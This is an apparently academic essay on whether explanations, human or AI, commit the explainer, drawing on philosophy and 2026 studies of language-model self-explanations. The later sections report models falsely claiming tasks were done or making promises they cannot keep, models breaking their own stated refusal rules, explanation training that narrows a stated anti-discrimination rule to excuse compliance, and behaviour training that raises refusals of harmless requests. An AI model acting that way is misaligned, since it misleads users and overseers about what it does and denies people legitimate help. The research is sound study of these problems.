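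A person is still bound by a commitment even if his words had no effect on him. If people were bound only by being changed by what they say, the most shameless would be the least bound.

The mechanism also works whether or not the reason was good. A manager who says he rejected an applicant for being a Capricorn, and hears himself explain why Capricorns are difficult, may be harder on the next one. McGeer acknowledges that the norms people enforce on one another can be unjust, and mentions norms about gender and race. Even a respectable reason can do harm. If the manager wanted someone cheaper but said that experience mattered, he may now turn away beginners who would have done well. His new consistency doesn't help the first applicant, who still hasn't been told why he rejected her.

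McGeer argues that it is fair to hold people to norms. Roughly, people who respond to criticism by explaining themselves, apologising or doing better show that they can learn from it, and this ability is a large part of what makes someone a responsible agent whom it is fair to criticise. By this argument, the manager is the right kind of person to blame if he has done something wrong. To establish whether hiring the second applicant was wrong, his colleagues need one of the arguments about generality or standing.

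The evidence does help to settle which excuses they should accept. If Pettit is right, a person who avows an attitude can't later plead that he misjudged his own mind. Choice blindness makes this seem harsh, since people misjudge their minds so easily, and it would be harsh if the question were what moved the manager on the first Monday, because he may have been honestly mistaken about that. But he has some control over whether he holds inexperience against later applicants. When he hires a beginner in the second week, he can say that he has changed his mind, but he can't so easily say that he never knew what he thought about experience, because he has had a week to decide.

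## Whether an AI system's explanation can commit it

Employers use AI systems to screen applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a convict will reoffend, although many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that even experts can't follow how they reach a result. John Zerilli and colleagues, and separately Cameron Buckner, have argued that human decisions are just as opaque. People often can't tell whether the reason they give for a decision was the real one, and we accept their reasons anyway. Buckner cites the choice-blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they hadn't made. According to this "equal opacity argument", we should be no stricter with machines, so it is enough for their decisions to come with the kind of reasons that people give. Zerilli asks only that we can use these reasons to predict what the system will do as well as we can use people's reasons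 to predict what they will do.

The reasons usually come from a second program. To explain why a system refused someone a loan, a well-known program called LIME makes many small changes to the application and records how the system responds. It then fits a simple formula to the results, such as

score ≈ *a* × income − *b* × debt + *c*

and presents the items with the most weight as the reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that such a formula holds only near the case it came from. An applicant called Steve may learn that he would have got the loan with a higher income, but LIME would find different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere. When the manager said "she lacks experience", his colleagues took the reason to extend to other applicants. Steve's explanation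 may not extend even to Stacey.

### Peters's reply

The philosopher Uwe Peters replied in 2022 that the equal opacity argument overlooks what people do after giving a reason. The reply draws on the idea of mindshaping, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People who give a reason tend to bring their later thinking and conduct into line with it.
2. So even a mistaken explanation can become a good guide to what they will do next.
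3. An explanation program has no effect on the system whose decisions it explains.
4. So its mistakes remain until a programmer finds them.
5. We trust people who give reasons partly because we expect them to live up to those reasons.
6. So if we get the same kind of reasons from an explanation program, we are likely to trust them more than we should.

Suppose a system predicts which convicts will be arrested again, and that age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The system relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program reports that it relied on age. Because of the correlation, someone who believes the explanation will often predict the system's results correctly, but she will keep getting them wrong for people such as older men from the ethnic group that the system rates as high-risk. An official who was swayed by ethnicity but sincerely gave age as the reason could start judging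 by age. This would not help the convict already judged, but it would make the official's explanation more accurate in later cases.

Programmers have a reason not to let the explanation program control the system. Companies use complicated systems because they are accurate, and making one follow a simple formula would usually make it less accurate. If the simple formula were good enough, the company could use it alone.

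Peters's evidence that people live up to their reasons is weaker. One example, much like that of the manager, is a recruiter who rejects someone for lack of experience and soon afterwards makes decisions that don't fit that reason. Peters expects people to criticise the recruiter for this, and infers from the rarity of such criticism that people mostly act as their reasons would lead us to expect. But criticism may be rare because few people hear about both decisions, or because a recruiter can nearly always find some difference between two applicants. Peters acknowledges that no study had compared how well human and machine explanations predict decisions, and concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. That seems safe, since people can at least correct themselves to fit the reasons they have given.

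Peters suggests telling people that explanation programs don't regulate the systems they explain, but worries that this would also make people distrust accurate systems. Peters later argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that such programs can still supply publicly available reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. The two positions are compatible because a reason can justify one output without influencing the next.

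### When one network decides and explains

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce both the decision and the explanation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes how such a model generates text. The model's network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program selects a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network starts again with the longer text.

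Suppose the manager's company has a language model screen two applicants in one conversation. Each piece of text then depends on everything before it:

- **First decision:** depends on the first application.
- **Explanation:** depends on the first application and the first decision.
- **Second decision:** depends on the first application, the first decision, the explanation and the second application.

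The explanation is now one of the causes of the second decision, so Peters's premise that explaining has no effect on the system that decides is false here. If the company has the model generate its reasons before its decision, they can influence even the first decision. But if someone opens a new conversation for the second applicant, the same model decides without the earlier explanation, using only the second application and any standing instructions from the company. Peters's premise is then true again, unless a person or a program copies the earlier explanation into the new conversation.

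Even within one conversation, a model's earlier statements can influence its later decisions without amounting to self-regulation. Peters has in mind people who try to conform to what they said and accept correction when they don't. A model's statement that experience is essential may make a consistent decision more likely, but a later instruction may outweigh it. The model's explanation may also have been wrong. When a user asks why it rejected someone, the network runs again on the transcript, and nothing guarantees that the explanation it produces describes the computation that led to the rejection.

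The risk of misplaced trust may be greater with language models than with LIME. A user who sees a chatbot apply its stated reason to three applicants has some evidence that it will do the same with the fourth. She may reasonably but wrongly assume that it would also do so for a colleague who starts a new conversation.

### Whether these explanations give reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI systems can have reasons, and that the people who use them need to know those reasons. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert wants to keep an applicant, April, in the running, but the system he consults leaves her out of its top three. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for his view, and if he can't find out why the system disagrees, he can only pick a side arbitrarily. In their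 view, he then isn't directly responsible for the decision.

If Herbert learns that the system marked April down for having less work experience than the others, he can look at her CV again. He may find that he or the system misread it. If he and the system agree about her experience but differ about how much it matters, he can think about that instead.

Baum and colleagues attribute reasons to a system using what they call a functional picture. On this picture, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in producing the output, whether or not anything is aware of it. In one of their examples, a program labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it. The snow is the program's reason, and because it is a bad reason, anyone who learns of it knows that the program has a fault.

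Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects that such an explanation fits neither of the main accounts of explaining by reasons. On causal accounts such as Davidson's, a person acts on a reason when the cause of the action includes an attitude that favours it. The snow raised the probability of the label "wolf", but it is unclear what in the program could amount to treating snow as a point in favour of that label. On interpretive accounts, closer to Dray's, the explanation must show why the decision seemed good from the decision-maker's point of view, and whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why snow should matter. This requires the decision-maker to have recognisable beliefs and concerns, and Graff denies that black-box models have any. Graff would call these explanations causal, and warns that people may rely on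 them too much if we call them reasons.

Language models make the interpretive account harder to apply. A model asked why snow matters can generate a sensible answer about where wolves live. But Graff requires the answer to be accurate, and this one may describe what a zoologist would have thought rather than anything that affected the label. Graff seems right that "reason" suggests more than LIME finds. Herbert can still use what LIME finds, because to check the system's work he needs to know what made a difference to the ranking, whether or not the system had an attitude towards it.

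Whether an explanation binds anyone depends less on this dispute than on whether anybody offers the consideration as support for the decision. The manager who really wanted to hire someone cheaper committed himself by offering inexperience as a point against the applicant, even though it wasn't his motivating reason.

Babic and colleagues similarly separate motivating reasons from normative ones. They argue that explanation programs are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, and that people affected by a decision are owed a justification, which needs only normative reasons. They compare this to an appeal, in which the judge asks whether the trial court's stated reasons are sound and normally doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, he should hear how his need and his chances of a successful transplant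 compare with other people's. They think people have to do this moral reasoning themselves, because the facts we can collect and train a model on don't settle which ethical principles to adopt.

Babic and colleagues also consider a hospital that decides, during a flu outbreak, to treat the sickest patients first. It then notices that most of the people it has treated are white, and switches to treating the poorest first. The final totals may look balanced, but the hospital has changed its rationale halfway through. They think it should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it, which may itself need justifying. A patient can object to the switch without knowing anything about the software, and the hospital has to answer. But a justification that needn't describe how the system works gives no assurance about what the system will do next. A hospital could sincerely tell patients that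 it treats the sickest first while its software gave priority to people who live nearby.

### Whether a model can undertake anything

Brandom thinks a speaker's commitments depend on the score that other speakers keep. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use his account to argue that we can't give a chatbot commitments by keeping score for it. They say that asserting something is an act the speaker is responsible for, and machines can't be responsible for anything, so machines can't assert anything.

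Sparrow and Flenady compare AI systems to Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green. To use a machine's output as testimony, we need a person to vouch for it. If someone challenges that person, "the machine said so" is only an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap and think we can never close it for good, because a community may always discover that it was wrong to rely on a machine it had accepted.

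In their view, machines aren't responsible because responsibility involves the possibility of remorse. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and it is hard to say what would count as remorse in something like a filing cabinet. They stress that their argument works with any other explanation of why machines aren't responsible. But the argument needs a demanding kind of responsibility. When the manager's colleague challenged him, his clearest duty was to answer, and she could stop relying on him whether or not he felt sorry. A chatbot can also generate an answer or a retraction, and users can stop relying on it.

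Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think this is still not enough. They argue that something can make assertions only if it is open to sanctions, which requires that losing credibility be bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for a system with no interests. We hold shameless people to their commitments even though they don't mind our distrust, but Butlin and Viebahn could reply that distrust still harms such people, who may lose work or friends. So their objection seems stronger than the one about remorse, at least while we have no good reason to think that chatbots have interests.

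Sparrow and Flenady also observe that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red, or be responsible for failing to stop. Language models now operate software and can do some of what they say they will do. This weakens the claim that their words never lead to action, but it doesn't affect the point about responsibility.

Keshet reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of a score, holding that an agent can have commitments only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself and it can treat its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. Their outputs vary because a program samples tokens at random, but randomness doesn't make a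 choice anyone's own. A model may generate a statement that people ought to keep promises, and elsewhere a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

The example doesn't help Keshet much. People contradict themselves too, and a user can paste both passages into one conversation and get a text that reconciles them. Keshet would call that a simulation of reasoning, so the argument depends on the claim that nothing means anything to the model. Keshet supports this claim partly by saying that models learn only to predict the next token of existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training. That description leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This doesn't show that the answers mean anything to the model, but describing training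 as learning to continue other people's sentences doesn't settle the question.

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't understand causal relations and so can't understand other minds, which speech acts require. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there is a serious case that chatbots assert things, but also weighty objections.

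If the chatbot isn't the speaker, its owner or maker may be. Many philosophers treat chatbots as proxies, so that an order placed through Amazon's Alexa creates obligations between the customer and Amazon. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this for orders but not for conversation. He imagines a future Alexa that adapts to its owner. It tells her that it will buy a new product on release, but it doesn't. Amazon can't explain why and finds no defect, since the manual warned her that the device would make mistakes while it learned. A promise is owed to a particular person, but nobody seems to owe her this one. Löhr calls this a speech-act responsibility gap. He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots or admit that we have no words for what they do when they seem to talk, and he prefers to broaden it.

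Löhr infers that Amazon isn't responsible partly because it can't control or predict what the device will say. But people are often bound by things they couldn't predict. If a shop's apprentice at the counter tells a customer she can return a coat within a month, the shop may have to take it back, even if nobody there expected him to say so. A notice that he is still learning might excuse a few slips, but it wouldn't let the shop disown everything he said. Löhr's argument works better for remarks that nobody would take as the company's, such as a companion app's promise to be more cheerful tomorrow, than for a rejection letter on the company's notepaper.

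In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A language model that changes its answer when someone points out a mistake is responding to a norm, and Leighton thinks this is enough for it to take part in linguistic practice. To own the norm, the model would have to treat what it said as a commitment for which others could hold it accountable, and he doesn't think it does. On this view, a user could get a hiring model to correct an inconsistency, but the model wouldn't have broken a commitment by being inconsistent.

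Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test of commitment that doesn't require us to find beliefs or desires inside a system. We choose a goal, change the limits under which the system works, and see whether it adapts so as to keep doing as well as those limits allow. Let *B* be the set of conditions under which it fails to do this. One system is more strongly committed than another if its *B* is a proper subset of the other's:

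- Anna eats meat only when she is starving, so *B* = {starvation}.
- Ben eats meat when he is starving or when refusing would be rude, so *B* = {starvation, social pressure}.

Anna is more committed to being vegan than Ben. If Ben ate meat only to be polite, neither person's exceptions would include all of the other's, and we couldn't say who was more committed. Fleig-Goldstein suggests testing language models by changing their prompts, for example by telling a model falsely that "strawberry" contains four Rs. We could similarly test whether a hiring model still counts inexperience against applicants when an application is very long or contains misleading advice.

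This would be useful to know, but the test measures how steadily a system pursues a goal, not whether anyone would have grounds to complain if it stopped. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system could be committed to winning at chess in this sense, yet losing would hardly wrong anyone. The test also gives the same result whether or not the system ever stated a reason.

### Who would be bound

Suppose an AI system rejects the first applicant on the company's behalf, gives inexperience as its reason, and accepts a beginner a week later. To hold anyone to that reason, we need something that still exists at the time of the second decision, that people can challenge, and that can put things right. The table compares four possibilities.

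| Candidate | Does it persist? | Can people challenge it? | Can it correct itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Only while it continues, or if something stores its text | Yes, if they have access to it | Yes, in its later outputs |
| The model version | Yes, until the developer retires it | Only through particular conversations | No, the developer has to retrain it |
| The trained character | Perhaps through several versions | Only through particular conversations | Within a conversation, but otherwise only through the developer |
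| The deployer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A conversation comes closest to Brandom's picture, because its text records what the user and the model have said, and a challenge can change what comes next. But a conversation can't carry out a promise after it ends. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that promise to remind a user of something tomorrow, although they won't run again until the user writes. They call such a promise empty because nothing in the system could carry it out, even when it is made. When they gave four small models requests of this kind and no suitable tools, the models made such a promise or falsely reported that the job was done in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for a leading model. A hiring model's assurance that it will treat later applicants the same way is also empty if nothing carries it into later conversations.

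A written record could help. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated workplace chats and found that an agent can track its promises in its own ledger. But the agent also has to know who can release it from a promise. The larger models tended to drop a promise when anyone told them to, including people to whom they hadn't made it. A recorded reason would be of little use to a rejected applicant if any colleague could cancel it.

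The model version lasts longer than a single conversation, because the network's internal settings stay the same from one conversation to the next. But it may be in thousands of conversations at once, and may give inexperience as a decisive reason in one and dismiss it in another. If a user points out the contradiction in one conversation, the others are unaffected. The developer can retrain the model, but that produces a new version, and we would have to decide whether it inherits the old one's commitments.

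Developers also train models to keep to a character, with a recognisable manner and settled values, which they may try to preserve in later versions. Such a character is a bit like the job of Brandom's bank employee, whose reason for wearing a necktie applies to everyone who works at the bank. The same role and its commitments would then apply in every conversation. This partly accounts for general standards that belong to the character, such as honesty, since a lie in any conversation would be out of character. It works less well for a reason given in a single conversation, because nothing has made that reason part of the role.

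The deployer, the company that uses the system to make its decisions, meets all three conditions. It can keep the letters, answer complaints and stop using a system that doesn't follow the reasons it gives. Keshet also leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. The company never weighed the first applicant's experience, but it let the system write to her in the company's name and so offered the reason as its own, much as if it had let a deputy sign the letter.

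Sparrow and Flenady warn that we may unjustly hold people to claims they had no way to check. This is a serious worry for Herbert if his employer expects him to sign whatever the system produces, but less so for the employer, who chose to send reasons and could have sent form letters. Even so, a company that sends a thousand explanations a day may have ranked inexperience above a good reference in some and below it in others before anyone there has read one.

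## Whether models act as their explanations say

A company can test whether its AI system's decisions match the explanations the system gives. It can take an application the system rejected, change a detail or two, resubmit it, and check whether the new decision fits the reason given for the old one. Researchers ran many tests like this on language models in 2026. Most examined self-explanations, which are a model's accounts of why it gave an answer or how it will handle a certain kind of request.

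### Accurate explanations and useful ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which only requires an explanation to convince people. Simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the system will do with related inputs.

Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone under 25 and gives lack of experience as the reason each time. The explanation is unfaithful, because experience played no part in its decisions. But most people under 25 have little experience, so an observer who believes the explanation can still predict most of the decisions. She will be wrong about a few applicants, such as a 50-year-old who is new to the trade. A printout of every number in the model's network would have the opposite fault, because it would include everything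 that produced the decision but nobody could use it to predict anything.

Researchers have no true account of a model's computation to compare its explanation with, so many of them instead test simulatability, which is how well the explanation lets an observer predict the model's decisions. Pres and colleagues think simulatability is what makes an explanation good. They imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy would be silly, but an auditor who was told it could work out when the model refuses too much and when it refuses too little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use simulatability as a test of faithfulness, because an observer who knows how a model decides should be able to predict its decisions. But an unfaithful explanation can also do quite well on this test, as the hiring model's explanation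 does until the 50-year-old applies.

A model can also give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this instead of relying on single runs. If a hiring model rejects a borderline applicant seven times out of ten, one decision that doesn't fit its explanation may be due to chance.

### How well explanations predict decisions

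*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended so much on the model and the task that people couldn't trust them in general. Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with newer models. They gave 18 models short descriptions from seven datasets, for example of a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might be about to quit. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. The researchers then chose a second case from the same dataset that differed in no more than two respects, and asked five other models to predict the original model's answer to it, before and after seeing the explanation.

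Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or one third. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is a gain of 11% to 37%.

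The researchers tested whether the explanations were only what any sensible person would write about the case. They replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was more capable, so a model's explanation seems to contain some information about that model in particular.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

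If the manager had done this, we would ask whether he had changed his mind, seen a relevant difference, broken a commitment or misreported his reason. GPT-5.2 can't have changed its mind between the two cases, because it answered each one separately. The cases differ only in who would die, and nothing in its explanation suggested that this mattered. The simplest diagnosis is that the explanation was wrong from the start and the model favoured saving the women both times.

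When Mayne and colleagues looked at predictions of people's incomes, changing a person's level of education made a misleading explanation about 40% more likely, but changing their sex or race did not make one more likely. This is some evidence against the idea that models give misleading explanations to hide their biases, perhaps because training discourages them from admitting to any. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the information that matters most to the task. Some of the misleading explanations may also be due to chance, since each model answered each case only once.

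These predictors were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. Participants saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and guessed how it would answer a changed version, such as one about a sports car. They guessed better when they could read the robot's explanation. Language models acting as judges also improved with explanations. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points, and a stronger one, which had done better without explanations, gained about 15. Explanations that a model wrote after answering helped about as much as the step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering.

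How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers changed the question. The human participants saw explanations only from GPT-4, an old model by 2026. It is also unclear what the participants learned from the explanations. An explanation that mentions how fast a cheetah runs helps with the question about the sports car by showing what the model takes to be true. The manager's colleagues, by contrast, usually know the facts about an applicant already and want to know how he will judge them.

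In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their rules instead of explanations of single answers. The models described how they handle 45 kinds of harmful request, including whether they ever make exceptions. Mittal then sent them requests of each kind in separate conversations and checked the responses against the rules.

| Model | Kinds of request it claimed always to refuse | Kinds for which it stated no clear rule | Responses that fitted its rules |
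|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 29% | 80% |

The two models that most often claimed to refuse everything followed their stated rules least consistently. The most consistent was o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. But for 13 of the 45 kinds of request, o4-mini stated no rule that Mittal could test.

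The figures may exaggerate the problem. Most of the test requests were reworded versions of a smaller set, and DeepSeek's model refused 66% of the originals but only 14% of the reworded ones. A program first sorted the responses by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have missed refusals that were worded differently. DeepSeek's model also helped classify the rules and responses, although it was one of the four models being tested.

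Mittal describes a model that breaks its stated rule as violating its own policy. This treats the rule as a standard the model is supposed to follow, but it could equally be an inaccurate description of what the model does. Developers train models to refuse by rewarding some responses and not others, and the rule a model states when asked may have had no influence on which requests it learned to refuse.

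### Training a model to agree with itself

Pres and colleagues try to close this gap with a method they call Self-CTRL. Ordinary training scores each of a model's outputs separately, so a model can learn to give good descriptions of its policy and good answers to requests without the two agreeing. Self-CTRL scores them in pairs:

1. One question asks about a policy, such as how the model handles requests that involve discrimination. The model generates an explanation.
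2. In a separate conversation, the model receives a particular request of that kind and generates a response.
3. A consistency function, φ, gives the pair a high score if the explanation predicts the response and a low one if it doesn't.
4. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The last step can change the responses, the explanations or both. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to an output. The researchers define a loss, which is a quantity that training tries to reduce, for each side:

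- *B* = −average of (log *p*(response) × φ)
- *E* = −average of (log *p*(explanation) × φ)
- *L* = λ*B* + (1 − λ)*E*

When λ is 1, training changes only how the model responds, which the researchers call behaviour training. When λ is 0, it changes only the explanations, which they call explanation training. Values in between mix the two. In practice, training compares several candidate explanations generated by the model with one typical response, and several candidate responses with one typical explanation.

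The researchers first tried explanation training on imaginary coins. They taught a model to write out flips of 100 named coins with different biases, and to state the probability of heads for 50 of them. The model could imitate the other 50 quite well, but it couldn't say how biased they were. Here φ is the logarithm of the probability that a coin with the stated bias would produce the model's own flips. If the model wrote seven heads and three tails, for example, it would score −6.1 for stating a bias of 0.7, −6.9 for 0.5 and −7.6 for 0.9.

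Self-CTRL used 40 of the coins whose biases the model had never learned to state, and the researchers kept the other ten for testing. They used *R*² to measure how closely the stated biases matched the model's flips. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. For the ten test coins, *R*² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A second model, which the researchers had taught the true biases of all the other coins, reached 0.62. Self-CTRL therefore did about as well without anyone telling the model the biases.

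The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and requests that test a model's principles. No formula can determine whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, so φ was the average verdict of a panel of language models instructed to apply different moral theories, such as utilitarianism. These judges tend to disagree when a rule is vague but should all give the same verdict when it is precise.

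A different model, acting as an auditor, then read each explanation and wrote one request that the tested model should refuse according to that explanation, and one that it should answer. The researchers also counted how often the tested model complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Training | Predicted refusals that came true | Gain in predicting responses from explanations | Failures on HarmBench |
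|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Explanations only | 92% | 0.81 | Lower, but by less than with behaviour training |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Behaviour training made the model much safer, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 1% to 10%. The model's explanations stayed vague, and reading them made another model's predictions worse (a negative gain). Explanation training made the model much easier to predict.

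To check what the stated rule adds to behaviour training, Pres and colleagues also trained the responses of another copy of the model, using judges who never saw the rule. This copy did slightly better on the auditor's test than the copy trained to follow the rule. The stated rule may therefore not have contributed much to the improvement on that test, perhaps because the judges' own idea of a good response was enough.

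### Which side should give way

In one of the researchers' examples, a user with a set of university applications asks the model to flag candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with the university's traditional values. Before training, the model stated a rule against generating content that promotes discrimination, but it offered to analyse the personal statements anyway. The panel gave this pair of rule and response a score of 0.

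After behaviour training, the model still had a rule against discrimination and now refused the request. After explanation training, it still complied, but it now stated a narrower rule for this kind of request, which was that it would not generate instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives or the addresses of public figures. Both pairs of rule and response scored 1.

The two kinds of training correspond to the two directions of fit. When a model's explanation and behaviour don match, explanation training changes the explanation, as the detective corrects his record, while behaviour training changes the behaviour, as the shopper corrects what is in the basket. The score is the same either way, so the researchers have to choose λ themselves. Horty's model of precedent has the same limitation, because it can show that two decisions conflict but not which of them was right.

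In the coin case, whether the explanation or the flips should change depends on what people want the coins for. The point here was to find out what the model does, so it seems obvious that the explanation should change. But if a developer had asked for fair coins and the model claimed that they were fair, the flips would be at fault. In the admissions case, most people would want the model to refuse, but they would have to argue that discrimination is wrong, which φ doesn't measure. Similarly, a manager whose colleagues caught him favouring his friends could become perfectly consistent by announcing that he favours them and continuing to do it.

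The narrowed rule also resembles the restrictive reinterpretation of a precedent that Mullins describes, except that a court has to defend its new reading. The model's new rule replaces the old one without a defense, and a user who hadn't seen the earlier version wouldn't know that the model had once claimed to avoid discrimination.

A model's explanations can also match its behaviour without being useful. Pres and colleagues found that models in training often came to report that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That might be true by the model's own idea of safety, but an auditor couldn't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. A model that claimed to refuse everything, and did, would also be consistent. The researchers dealt with these problems by asking for specific limits and conditions, and by penalising refusals that the stated rule didn't require.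 They don't claim that the method would make a model consistent in every domain, and they didn't test it against users who try to trick the model.

Even where Self-CTRL works, the explanation and the response still come from separate conversations, and the researchers' scoring during training brings them into line. The method doesn't teach a model to look up its rule before it answers. By contrast, when people speak of holding the manager to his reason, they imagine that he or a colleague will remember it when the next application arrives.

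### The pull of an earlier answer

Within a single conversation, earlier text can directly affect later answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open-weight models. He wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and combined them into 3,600 ordered pairs. For each pair, he inserted an answer to the first question as if the model had given it, then measured how the model answered the second.

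Let ℓ be the logarithm of the odds that the model says yes to the second question. The coupling of the pair is

κ = ℓ(after Yes) − ℓ(after No)

Suppose a model has an 80% probability of answering Yes to the second question after answering Yes to the first, and a 60% probability after answering No. The odds of a second Yes are then 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so κ = ln 4 − ln 1.5 ≈ 0.98. A positive κ means that giving an answer to the first question makes the same answer to the second more likely. If the probabilities were swapped, κ would be −0.98, and a first Yes would make a second Yes less likely.

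Armstrong then looked for the source of this effect inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. For each question, he subtracted the list for No from the list for Yes to get what he calls a commitment direction, then averaged these into one shared direction for each model. He ablated this direction by replacing each list's component along it with a typical value, so that the model could no longer use it to distinguish Yes from No. This left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while ablating a random direction left most or all of it.

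"Commitment" overstates this effect. In some models the pull was mostly negative. That needn't be inconsistent, because someone who has called a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable. But in one model the pull was positive for only 12% of pairs when the model was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and for 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so their content can't explain the difference. In two other models, removing the direction reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked in isolation. Armstrong concludes that the direction is also part of a general tendency to say yes or no.

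The models did not choose their first answers, which were inserted. This is rather like handing someone the photograph they rejected in a choice blindness experiment, and in both cases the substitution influenced what came next. But the people in those experiments gave reasons, whereas nobody asked Armstrong's models for any. A bare Yes to "Is chess a sport?" doesn't reveal which feature of chess mattered, so a listener has little to hold the speaker to when the next question is about darts.

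We could test whether a model is answerable to a reason it has given by challenging the model. An answerable speaker must either point to a relevant difference between the cases or take something back, and it matters whether the difference is a good one. If an earlier answer merely makes a consistent later one more likely, that influence works the same way whether the earlier answer was right or wrong, and nobody has to point out a conflict. The influence can also disappear without anyone settling the question. If a drug stopped the manager's earlier decisions from influencing him, his colleagues could still ask him to explain the second hire.

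### What models report and what they do

Some self-explanations, such as "I'm stuck", describe a model's state. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether these reports change with the situation or only with the surrounding wording. Four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

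In some runs, the models also had a tool that supposedly reset their internal state and relieved strain. It did nothing except return a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A neutrally described tool that reported that the system was working normally had a smaller effect. Szeider found that the relief tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. Two of the models still showed the effect even when instructed to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

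Szeider doesn't conclude that the ratings misreport something inside the model. The wording might change an internal state, which the ratings then reflect accurately. Either way, a user who took a lower rating as a sign of progress would be mistaken. A rating of strain isn't a reason for a decision, so the experiment bears on the manager's case only indirectly. It shows how easily the wording of a situation can change what a model reports about itself.

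*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's information with its actions. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid with walls. The researchers used activity inside the network to estimate the model's belief about its position, and used its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move according to those estimates.

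Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the model's moves closer to its beliefs and values. But the estimates of value predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from these poor estimates rather than a failure to act on beliefs.

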